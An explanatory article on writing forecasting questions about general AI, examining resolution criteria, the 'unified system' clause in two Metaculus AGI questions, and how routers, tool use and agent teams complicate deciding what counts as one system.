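# Writing forecasting questions about general AI that do not depend on how the system is built

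## What a forecasting question about general AI has to settle

A forecasting question asks people for the probability of a future event and includes written rules for judging later whether it happened. Platforms such as Metaculus publish these questions on elections, wars, prices and technology, then collect and score the forecasts. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if the event occurs. Both kinds of site have long covered general AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, which is AI that can do roughly the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, so each question has to set its own, and the forecast depends a good deal on that choice.

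### How a question resolves

The question "Will general AI exist before January 1, 2035?" is not yet usable because it lacks resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how the question comes out. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a writer should leave the resolver little discretion by defining terms even at the risk of pedantry, naming sources, working through borderline cases in advance and saying what happens if a source stops publishing. The platform strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, because people have already forecast on the old wording. This is difficult for questions about AI, because the writer has to describe a machine that somebody may build in the 2030s by methods nobody uses yet. Gil (2021) points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that long-term questions are harder to specify because the world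 has more time to change after they are written.

When the event happens or the deadline passes, a resolver applies the criteria. The resolver can be a person, a committee or the platform. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. The resolver answers yes or no, or annuls the question, in which case forecasters usually get nothing for their work. Because administrators have limited time, Metaculus rejects questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough. An administrator can look up an inflation figure in that time, but can't find out how a company's AI system works.

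The last thing to settle is how to score the forecast. A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and forecasts 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If the same person forecasts 50% or 10%, the expected score worsens to 0.25. The rule is meant to reward people for reporting what they believe, as explained by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a large forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community (Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*).

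However, the resolver determines the y in that formula. A forecaster who wants a good score has to predict whether some system will meet the resolution criteria, and general AI matters only so far as the criteria capture it. This is clearer with relative scores, such as the Peer score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, which compares each forecast with all the others on the same question. A forecaster can gain as much on that score by reading the criteria more carefully than others as by understanding AI better.

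### The clairvoyance test

Question writers have an old check for whether their criteria are definite. A clairvoyant who sees the whole future should be able to answer the question without asking what the writer meant.

The clairvoyance test is older than Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, although Metaculus credits it to him. It comes from decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, and traces back to a group at SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) whose analysts interviewed experts and turned their judgment into probabilities. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) described that practice for a management journal. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), which grew out of a 1973 text, defines the "Clairvoyance Test" in its glossary as asking whether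 a clairvoyant could give the value of an uncertain quantity as a single number without asking for clarification.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson give the example of the price of wheat in 1980. A clairvoyant couldn't answer, because the phrase doesn't specify how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, or whether the price is for buying or selling. They consider the question well defined if it asks for the closing price on the Chicago Commodity Exchange on June 30, 1980, for a lot of 10,000 bushels. This version still doesn't specify the kind of wheat. Anyone trying to define general intelligence should expect to miss a few conditions too, since two specialists in clear questions missed one of the five they had just listed.

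Questions about AI easily fail the clairvoyance test. One of Metaculus' examples of a failure is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "AGI" among the terms that can have many meanings. A clairvoyant who could describe every machine running in December 2034 would still have to ask which of them you count as AGI. When a big question cannot pass the test, Metaculus suggests asking several smaller ones that can.

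A question that a clairvoyant could answer may still be impossible to resolve, because the resolver sees only what is public. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that write forecasting questions and later resolve them. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand and concluded that three deserved annulment, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had halted the collection of one figure, and in the other two cases the sources that the question allowed did not publish what it asked for. A condition such as "the system consists of a single neural network" has the same weakness. Its meaning is fairly clear and a clairvoyant could check it, but a resolver without access to the company's servers could not.

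### Agreement between resolvers, and relevance

Resolution criteria should lead different resolvers, working separately, to the same verdict. Bosse and colleagues gave 1,499 questions on topics such as regulation, markets, court cases and diplomacy to three AI agents that all ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and could search the web. Every question had already received top marks for clarity from an automatic filter, but the agents failed to agree on 131 of them, nearly 9%. Two of the agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Questions written by people also run into trouble, and they put Metaculus' historical rate of annulment at about 8%. None of the questions given to the agents were about general AI, but terms like "human-level" or "general" would probably divide resolvers at least as much as a court ruling does.

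A question should also be relevant, meaning that its resolution should match what people wanted to know. Everyone can agree on how a question resolves even if it isn't relevant. Gil recounts a contract on the prediction market Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch. North Korea did launch, but the department declined to confirm anything, citing national security, and the exchange resolved the contract as no. Anyone applying the rules would have reached the same verdict, but it was the wrong answer to the question traders thought they were betting on.

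A gap between a question's title and its criteria harms different people depending on whether forecasters notice it. In the missile case, they apparently did not. They forecast the launch itself, so the people who wanted that forecast got it, and the traders lost their money. If forecasters do notice the gap, they forecast whether the criteria will be met, and the person who asked the question gets a number about something else. Gil draws this distinction for forecasting in general. It matters a great deal for general AI, where a question may stay open for a decade and forecasters have years to find every such gap.

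Tetlock described a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. Policymakers care about whether the eurozone will hold together, but the questions a tournament can resolve cleanly are narrower, such as what the yield on Spanish bonds will be. His remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions, each of which slightly shifts the odds on the large one. Margaret Levi objected that a series of separate incidents might never add up to a country being more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they need not, and said that the cluster shifts a debate toward one side without proving that side right.

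Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, went further and proposed a way to put a number on relevance before anything resolves. Take a small event A and a large later event X. Ask forecasters for the probability of X if A happens, and again if it does not. Then compute

Evidence ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average spread of the forecasts within each case)

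where the spread is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant. The ratio is high when A makes a large difference to what people expect and they agree on the difference. In the paper's illustration, which uses invented figures, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a test of software engineering by 2030. If that happens, forecasters give a 45% chance to world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045; if it does not, they give 10%. The contrast is a question about the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, after which the growth forecast stands at 15% either way. Resolvers would have no trouble with the baseball, and its ratio is about zero.

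A writer can also try to keep a question relevant by letting a trusted resolver follow its spirit when the literal wording gives the wrong result. Metaculus leans slightly this way in its checklist for approving questions. When a question names a source, the default assumption is that forecasters want to predict the true answer rather than whatever the source publishes, unless the author has stressed otherwise. Under a default like that, other evidence of a missile launch might have counted. But forecasters must then guess what the resolver will think. Gil says that letting a moderator revise a flawed question after it has opened works if the question had a clear and coherent spirit to begin with, and the same condition applies here. Questions about general AI tend not to meet it, because some people who ask them want to know when machines could replace most office workers, while others want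 to know whether a machine has a single mind that can turn to anything, and the two groups would count different systems as general AI.

### What can sit behind one answer

Much of that disagreement concerns construction. Engineers can build something that answers like a single system in at least five ways.

- One network: a single neural network takes in the request and produces the answer itself.
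- One model with tools: a single model does the reasoning, and the software around it, called a harness, lets it search the web, run code or call on a separate program such as a chess engine.
- A router over several models: a component called the router reads each request and passes it to one of several models. Some of these may be specialists, built for one kind of task, but the user sees one name and one text box.
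- A team of agents: several models, or several copies of the same one, split up a task, exchange messages and check each other's work before an answer comes out.
- A market of separate services: independent companies each sell one ability, and a piece of software buys whatever the task requires. Nobody designed the whole.

Real products can combine these designs, for instance by using a router to send hard requests to a team. A useful general term is "composite system", meaning several models or programs that together answer as one. Routers, teams and markets all fit this definition. A model with tools fits only if a tool such as a chess engine counts as part of the system, rather than as something the system uses, the way a person uses a calculator.

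The resolver that Bosse and colleagues built is a small composite system. Three Gemini agents research each question, and if they disagree, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 breaks the tie. The resolver returns yes, no or annulled. Without the paper's description of the design, someone who saw these verdicts could not tell whether one model or four agents produced them.

Companies seldom describe their commercial products this fully. The router and the harness run on the company's servers, and the text a user gets back need not show how many models handled the request. The company can replace a component overnight without renaming the product, and it wants to hide the design from competitors. An outsider can look for hints, such as an odd delay or a sudden change of style, but style is weak evidence because one network can write in many styles and a well-built system of several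 models can keep to one. When a product relies on services bought from other firms, even the company that sells it may not know what its suppliers are running.

### Two decisions for the question writer

The writer of a forecasting question about general AI has to set a system boundary, a rule for which components count as part of the system being tested. If a language model writes an essay and passes a chess position to a chess engine, has one system done both tasks? Even a clairvoyant who knew exactly how the two were connected couldn't answer, because the answer depends on what the writer meant by "system". Some Metaculus questions about general AI deal with this by requiring a "unified" system, but then "unified" has to be defined too.

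The writer must also decide whether to judge a system by its behaviour alone. A behavioural test considers only a system's inputs and outputs, so anyone with access to the system can run it and argue about the results. Criteria that also cover how the developers built the system may be closer to what some people mean by general intelligence, but they make the verdict depend on facts the developer can withhold. Even with a behavioural test, someone must specify whether the system may rely on a search engine, a rented specialist from another company, or an employee who secretly types the difficult answers.

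## The "unified system" clause in two Metaculus questions

Two long-running Metaculus questions require a single "unified" software system, and forecasters can read the definition of "unified" either as a rule about how developers built the system or as a rule about what it can do. Question 3479 asks for the date of the first public announcement of a "weakly general" AI system. Question 5121 drops "weakly" and sets harder tasks. Many people have had to choose between the two readings, since about 1,800 had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second by the second half of 2026.

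### The criteria of question 3479

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a Metaculus question by an author named Anthony, opened on January 18, 2020. An early version had a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and presented its four criteria as a definition of AGI. All four were meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

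- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. The test had to be of the kind that would win the Silver Prize in the Loebner contest, a competition for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. The items turn on ambiguous words that take common sense to interpret. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", the machine has to work out that "it" means the ladder.
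- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The training data could include other mathematics problems but had to contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

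Anthony conceded in the text that AGI is hard to define precisely. He described the criteria as arguably a somewhat lower bar than those in a separate question about whether machines could match people in an adversarial test.

The title later changed to "weakly general AI", and the criteria now define only an "AI system". The limit of ten SAT exams was also removed, probably at a different time, because people arguing online about the "weak AGI" question were still quoting it. Metaculus does not appear to have published a reason for either edit. The new title suits a question whose author had called its bar low, and it distinguishes 3479 from the harder 5121. A good reason to drop the SAT limit would have been that a model trained on much of the public web has very likely seen more than ten exams, and no outsider can count them. But Metaculus' guidelines strongly discourage changing a question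 after people have forecast on it, and removing a condition makes an early date more likely.

### The criteria of question 5121

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* keeps this structure but makes the tasks much harder. They now only have to be possible for "at least some humans", rather than easy for a typical graduate. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the question's text from March 2026.

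- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants, and to unmask the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that people can read. The system gets suitable robotic hardware but has to work on its own.
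- Average at least 90% across all the subjects in a set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU.
- Solve at least 90% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

The third criterion used to be stricter. An older summary on Longterm Wiki also includes a minimum of 75% in every subject, which is not in the March 2026 text. With only the average left, a system could score zero in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and still pass by scoring 92% in the other 56. That is strange for a question about generality, although a system that good elsewhere would be unlikely to fail one subject completely.

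The Turing test criterion is also unevenly worded. The system has to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, and the test need only be "sufficiently similar" to the one described. Metaculus' administrators decide whether the test was well designed.

### What "unified" means

In question 3479, a system is unified if it is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd item, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the video game. According to a note in parentheses, the clause is meant to require a single system that applies to many problems, rather than one simply "cobbled together" from parts that are each "specialized" to tasks like the four in the list. It is not really meant to require introspection as an extra ability.

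Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of question 5121 titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The copy contains the same clause with new examples, in which the system might explain its reasoning on one of the exam-style questions or report its progress while assembling the model car.

The clause's stated purpose is about how a system is built, but its examples describe what the system does. In early 2020 the two probably seemed to go together, because the programs that played Atari games well had no language and the programs that wrote fluent text couldn't see a screen. If a system could play Montezuma's Revenge and talk about the game at the same time, its developers had probably done some real work to integrate those abilities. Language models have since made that inference much weaker, because a model that can read text and images can comment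 on almost any other program's work.

Suppose a company builds a composite system for question 3479. A router sends SAT pages to a mathematics program, Winograd sentences to a classifier and screenshots to an agent trained only on Montezuma's Revenge. Each specialist writes a log. The mathematics program records its steps, and the game agent records the room number, the nearby objects and its next target. A language model handles conversation and uses the logs to answer questions about what the specialists are doing. When asked about the game, it replies that it is in the seventh room, waiting for a skull to roll past so that it can reach the key. This product does everything in the examples, but Anthony wrote the clause to exclude systems like it.

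Even without the logs, the language model could look at the screen and describe what is there, or invent a plausible explanation for an SAT answer that another program supplied. A listener would have trouble telling an invented explanation from a report of the real reasoning.

The opposite case is a little harder to construct, because the system must still hold a conversation to pass the Turing test. Suppose a developer trains one neural network on text, images and games together, with a single stream of output that carries words during a chat and joystick moves during a game. If someone asks for a progress report in the middle of a level, the network must either ignore the request or stop playing. On an SAT page, it answers directly and can't explain how it got the answer, much as people often can't explain how they knew that "it" was the ladder. Nobody assembled this network from specialist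 systems, and it might apply to hundreds of other tasks, yet it does none of the things in the examples.

The examples are the only part of the definition that an outsider can easily check. They follow the words "for example", so a system doesn't strictly have to match them. But a resolver who sets them aside has to find out how the system works inside, and the company may not want to disclose that.

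Even the stated purpose is ambiguous. The word "simply" suggests that some joining together is acceptable, and the clause rules out only sub-systems "specialized" to tasks like the ones in the list. A literal reader could accept a router over three general-purpose models, because none of them is specialized in that way. The same reader might reject a single network trained only on the four tasks, because it would not apply to many problems. On this reading, the clause is mostly about breadth, and the number of components hardly matters. That may well be closest to what Anthony intended, but the wording allows other readings.

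### Who decides

Question 3479 can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by developers that an existing system satisfies the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. According to Manifold's copy of question 5121, that question resolves through whichever comes first: a demonstration, a developer's statement, or a decision by a committee with the same makeup.

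The author therefore has one vote and picks the other two voters. That may be reasonable, since he knows best what he meant, but forecasters have to guess how he and two unnamed experts will read an ambiguous clause, possibly many years from now. Suppose two forecasters both see an 80% chance that some product will do all four tasks in question 3479 by the end of 2028. One expects the committee to be relaxed about composite systems and gives a 90% chance that it will accept the product as unified, while the other expects a strict reading and gives 30%. Their forecasts are then 72% and 24%, although they agree about the progress of AI.

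To resolve either question, a developer's statement has to be about the criteria. On September 3, Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether the new model met that definition. His statement wouldn't resolve either question, because he was talking about AGI in general, not about Atari games or model cars.

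### How forecasters and bettors read the clause

Some readers have treated explanation as a requirement in addition to the four tasks. In 2023 The Decoder, an AI news site, said the system in question 5121 must be unified and able to explain its actions. That description matches the examples but gives them more weight than the note in parentheses allows.

Others have read the clause as a guarantee of broad ability. In an online argument about what the Metaculus forecasts imply for self-improving AI, one commenter quoted the words about "cobbled together" sub-systems and reasoned that a qualifying AI could also do AI research. Another replied that a single neural network trained on several tasks is not a cobbled-together set of sub-systems. If so, a fairly narrow network could satisfy the clause, and the forecast implies little about AI research. One participant concluded that with so many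 interpretations, the question "doesn't really forecast anything". That overstates the problem, because the four tasks are reasonably definite. The clause changes the outcome only if people can dispute whether the first system to do all four is unified, which is quite likely with today's products.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus forecast for question 3479 pointed to October 18, 2025. One trader bet 500 units of play money on no, citing the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. The market itself, however, was supposed to resolve by agreement among industry experts, which another participant refused to accept, arguing that experts are biased.

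Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% yes in April 2026, though only a handful of people had traded, so the figure is closer to a few people's opinions than to a market estimate. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, could still satisfy question 5121, the harder of the two Metaculus questions. The "unified" clause doesn't address that worry under either reading.

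### One Atari game left

By early 2026 some commentators thought that AI had met every criterion in question 3479 except the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarizes a March 10 post on X by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, citing the researcher Stefan Schubert. According to the post, GPT-4.5 (released by OpenAI in 2025) had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 (2020) had met the Winograd criterion and GPT-4 (2023) had met the SAT criterion. Blockchain.News also reported a similar tally that Mollick posted on February 14.

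The tally uses looser criteria than the question. The summary lists the SAT result as about 75% accuracy, but the question requires the 75th percentile of students, which is a different measure. The summary also lists GPT-3 as passing the Winograd Schema Challenge, but doesn't specify a robust version such as Winogrande. Finally, the three results come from three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. Newer models can generally do what older ones could, so a single current model would probably pass all three. Someone would still have to demonstrate this, because adding up the best results of separate models treats them as one cobbled-together system.

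The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because it gives points only after long sequences of correct moves. The criterion in question 3479 links to Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017), which closed to forecasts in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of learning. It is due to close in 2035, and its median forecast at one point was January 29, 2026.

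*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tests Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen. It argues that the criterion had been met as originally intended, even though Operator struggled with the exact challenge. It also suggests that question 3479 had been resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. But GPT-3 handled text and Agent57 played Atari games. The "unified" clause was meant to exclude combinations of separate specialized systems, so these two are a poor example of the question's spirit.

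More recent models learn unfamiliar games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that the player has to work out without instructions. Its score depended heavily on the surrounding software, at 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test quick reactions the way an Atari game does, and a good score there doesn't satisfy the criterion. Still, the results make it hard to believe that learning a 1984 game is beyond current AI.

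The 100-hour limit isn't obviously prohibitive either. A model that chose four moves a second would make 1.44 million decisions in 100 hours of play. At one cent each, they would cost $14,400, less than the $19,000 spent on the better ARC-AGI-3 run. The item may remain open partly because nobody has much reason to attempt it under the stated conditions. Anyone who does will face an argument about what "learn" means, since a large language model was probably trained on descriptions of the game, and perhaps complete walkthroughs, before it starts playing.

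### Where the forecasts stand

Both questions were still open in the most recent available Metaculus listing, which dates from between July and October 2026. The median forecast, the date with half of the probability before it and half after, was then September 3, 2027 for question 3479 and November 8, 2030 for question 5121.

| Date of forecast | Median for 3479 | Median for 5121 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
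| 2023 | – | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

The middle half of the latest forecast for question 3479 runs from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. The early date can still make sense after it has passed, because the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its abilities, even if the committee recognizes the system much later. A forecaster who thinks an existing model could already qualify should therefore put some probability on past dates.

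The median for question 5121 moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. It then moved slightly later between 2023 and June 2026, although AI improved enormously in that time. The model car task is a likely reason, because better language models don't automatically bring better robots. The "unified" clause would also matter most for this task, since a developer might well use one model to read the instructions and another to move the robot's hands. But the median combines beliefs about robotics, the other tasks, the clause and the committee, and nobody can tell from the date alone how much each contributed.

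## Deciding which combinations of models count as one system

The claim that AI can do every task on a list has two readings. It can mean that for every task some machine does it, or that some machine does every task. If D(m, t) stands for "machine m can do task t", the readings are

- for every t there is an m such that D(m, t)
- there is an m such that for every t, D(m, t)

The second implies the first, but not the other way round. If the only machines were a superb chess program, a superb translation program and a superb driving program, there would be a machine for each of the three tasks, but no machine that could do two of them.

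When the list is short and public, though, satisfying the second reading takes little more work than satisfying the first. An engineer can put a router in front of the three programs, and the combined system does everything on the list. Making the three tasks harder doesn't prevent this, because the engineer knows the tasks in advance and the router only has to tell them apart. An SAT page is easy to distinguish from an Atari screen, which may be part of why Anthony added a "unified" clause to his four tasks.

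### How far a router gets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each specialist succeeds on 97% of the tasks in its own field, and that the router picks the right specialist 98% of the time. If every misrouted task fails, the composite system succeeds on

0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 95%

of the tasks. A generalist with a score of 95% would look the same from outside.

Now suppose that 30% of the tasks fit no specialist, and that the system succeeds on only 10% of those. Its score falls to

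0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 70%

A long task can do the same damage even if every part of it is familiar. If it needs five specialists in sequence, and each of the four handovers has a 95% chance of passing on everything the next specialist needs, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.97⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 70%

*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a team of agents the same way, multiplying each agent's chance of success given what it receives from the others. A generalist that did each of the five steps with 97% reliability and had nothing to hand over would finish 86% of the time. These calculations assume that mistakes go uncaught, so a system that checks its own work would do better.

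These numbers don't show that a single network can handle unfamiliar tasks, since it may fail on them too. A composite system can handle some of them if its router can fall back on a general model. If that model succeeds on 80% of the unfamiliar tasks, the 70% in the second example becomes about 91%. The drop comes from narrow coverage, and the number of parts is only a rough indicator of how narrow the coverage is.

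A combination of small models can beat a leading model when the list of tasks is known in advance. *The Avengers* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined ten open models of about 7 billion parameters each. Its program sorted sample questions into 64 clusters by meaning and recorded which model did best in each. It then sent each new question to the best model for the nearest cluster, ran that model ten times, and chose the most common answer. On average over 15 data sets, the combination beat GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's flagship. The program sent about half of the questions from one science test to a model built for finance, so the most useful specialist isn't always the one labelled for the subject. But the program had a known list of tasks, because it learned from 70% of each data set before answering the rest.

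A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of question can provide most of the benefit of a router. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions of seven types, in three languages, to 14 models, and counted an answer only if the model got it right in two separate runs. The best single model answered 245. It missed 29 questions that some other model could answer, and choosing one model in advance for each type of question recovered 21 of them. Lee's final table answered 262 questions for less than half the price of the best single model. Lee chose the table and scored it on the same questions, which inflates the result.

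Routers do worse when the kind of task is new. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, studied a common design that compares each request with the 100 most similar ones in its training data and picks the model that did best on those. On one collection of benchmarks, 95.5% of these neighbours came from the same benchmark as the request. When the researchers removed that benchmark from the training data, most of the neighbours came from one other benchmark, which was rarely the best guide to which model to use. The router then scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, against 0.6618 for always using the best single model. Comparing requests by a language model's internal state instead raised the score to 0.7007.

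*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reported a larger gap. Two older routers averaged 44.55% and 52.45% on three benchmarks that were not in their training, while the largest single model available to them averaged 64.50%. The paper's own router reached 66.08%. Many routers therefore do poorly on new tasks, but this weakness is not inevitable.

The 98% in the first example is also a generous assumption. In *ScoutRoute* (2026), a router sent about 72% of requests on two specialist benchmarks to the intended specialist. If every misrouted request failed, a system of specialists with 97% accuracy would again score about 70%. In practice, other models can often answer misrouted requests, especially when all the models are generalists.

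### Five possible boundaries

A question writer can draw the system boundary in at least five places.

| Boundary | What counts | What doesn't | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model | One set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces | A router over several models; a team of different models | Inspect the weights if they are public; otherwise rely on the developer |
| One product behind one interface | Everything the seller supplies under one name, including routers and tools | Combinations that the user has to assemble | Buy access and run the tasks |
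| One developer's systems | Separate products from one company, such as a chatbot and a robot controller | Models from other companies | Run each task on the company's best product and ask about suppliers |
| Any combination of available AI | Whatever somebody builds from AI that outsiders can obtain | Unreleased models; programs that nobody has connected | Build the combination, or find someone who has, and run it |
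| AI as a whole | A different machine for every task, connected or not | Nothing, if some AI can do the task | Find one demonstration for each task |

The last row is the "for every task some machine does it" reading, which some surveys also use when asking about machines in general. The first, second and fourth rows require one machine, in an increasingly loose sense. The third is ambiguous unless the question writer says whether the company must connect its products. If 50 unconnected programs could qualify, the question would be about the range of products a company offers.

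If the tasks and the deadline stay the same, a looser boundary cannot make yes less likely. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that one trained model will do the tasks should give at least 40% to AI as a whole. The exception is a model that a company keeps to itself, which can meet the first boundary in the table without meeting the second or fourth. A writer who is unsure which boundary to use could ask the question once with each of two boundaries and compare the forecasts to see how much the choice matters.

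The product boundary is by far the easiest to check, because a resolver can buy the product and test it. If a question allows any combination of available AI, a failed attempt proves little. The resolver may have picked the wrong models or connected them badly, and nobody can try every combination. A "no" at the deadline then means only that nobody has publicly succeeded, perhaps because, as with the Atari game, nobody had much reason to try.

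### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Such a network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate that activates a few of them for each piece of input. Because the name sounds like a panel of specialists, a question that banned "joined specialists" without defining them might exclude this design by accident.

Liao and colleagues describe both mixtures of experts and routed agents as ways of sending inputs to specialized parts, but they distinguish the two. In a mixture of experts, the gate and the experts are trained together, and the gate selects experts within a single pass through the network. Separate agents have their own parameters and can work through many steps, use tools and query one another in any order. A mixture of experts is therefore one trained model under the first boundary, and a resolver doesn't need to know whether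 a closed model uses this design.

A developer could still exploit this by training a chess network and a translation network separately, adding a gate and saving the result as one file. To exclude that, the writer would have to require that the parts were trained together, and the resolver would then need the training history as well as the weights.

### The router in GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, *Introducing GPT-5* described its combination of models under the heading "One unified system". The *GPT-5 System Card* lists the parts as a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it needed and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". It kept learning from signals such as when users switched models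 by hand. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

GPT-5 clearly fits the product boundary. As a whole it fails the one-model boundary, although each of its models could pass separately. Developers could also use the reasoning model directly, without the router. OpenAI wrote that it planned to merge the abilities into a single model in the near future. If a question with a one-model boundary had been open at the time, forecasters would have had to predict when the merger would happen as well as what the system could do.

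GPT-5's two main models were both general language models that differed mainly in speed and depth, not specialists of the kind the router argument describes. Excluding GPT-5 because it had a router would therefore have had little to do with its breadth. Outsiders have not settled on what to call it either. *RouterArena* (2025) tested GPT-5 as a router, alongside products that only choose among models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's presentation deliberately blurs the definition of "model", because the public now counts the routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning settings as part of it.

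A product can also change while a question is open. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-priced Go plans to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The router still worked elsewhere, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* described it choosing between models in February 2026. Someone who ran a test on a free account in November 2025 and again in January 2026 would have tested different systems under the same name.

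In October 2026, the name GPT-6 in ChatGPT covered three models, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*. Paying users got Sol, free and Go users got Luna, and the Pro setting ran on Astra. Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* reports that Luna is less capable than Sol. For business customers, access to Pro can also depend on an administrator's settings, according to OpenAI's help page. A question with a product boundary should therefore name the plan and the setting, or say that any version on public sale will do, and the resolver should record the date.

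### Specialists made by a generalist

A general model can also write or train the specialist it needs. ChatGPT already does a modest version of this. In the announcement that Search Engine Journal quotes, OpenAI suggests asking it for a tool such as a savings calculator, a bill splitter or a small game. Each program does one thing, but it would be odd to call ChatGPT narrow for writing it, just as we would still credit a person with doing their taxes if they built a spreadsheet to do them.

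More ambitious versions involve training new specialists. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect in *From AGI to ASI* that advanced AI systems could simulate many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist, run many copies of it while there is demand, and then switch them off. Suppose the system in the earlier example, where 30% of tasks fit no specialist, could build a good one for half of those tasks. Its overall score would rise from 70% to about 82%, and the improvement would reflect real generality.

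Whether a specialist's result counts as the system's own work seems to depend on when the specialist was made. It counts if the system makes the specialist after receiving the task, within the time and resources the test allows. If the developer prepared the specialist beforehand because it knew the task was coming, the result shows only that somebody could build a program for that task. A question can apply this rule by fixing the system's contents at the start of the test and counting whatever the system makes afterwards.

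The one-model boundary works badly when a model builds its own tools. A calculator that the model writes as ordinary code would be allowed, because it has no trained weights. But if the model trains a small image classifier, a strict resolver would have to reject it as a second set of weights, even though training a classifier on the spot is probably more impressive than writing a calculator.

### Teams of agents

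Genewein and colleagues mention several large AI projects. In one, AI moved a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. In another, it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed them and drafted fixes. They also mention tournaments in which several agents propose and compare new uses for existing drugs.

Whether such a project is the work of one system depends on which models took part. A thousand copies of one model share a single set of weights even if each has different instructions, whereas three models from different companies don't, even if they do less work. The one-model boundary therefore needs a sentence about copies, because "one model" could mean one set of weights or one running instance. The product boundary doesn't need that sentence if a company sells the whole team as a service.

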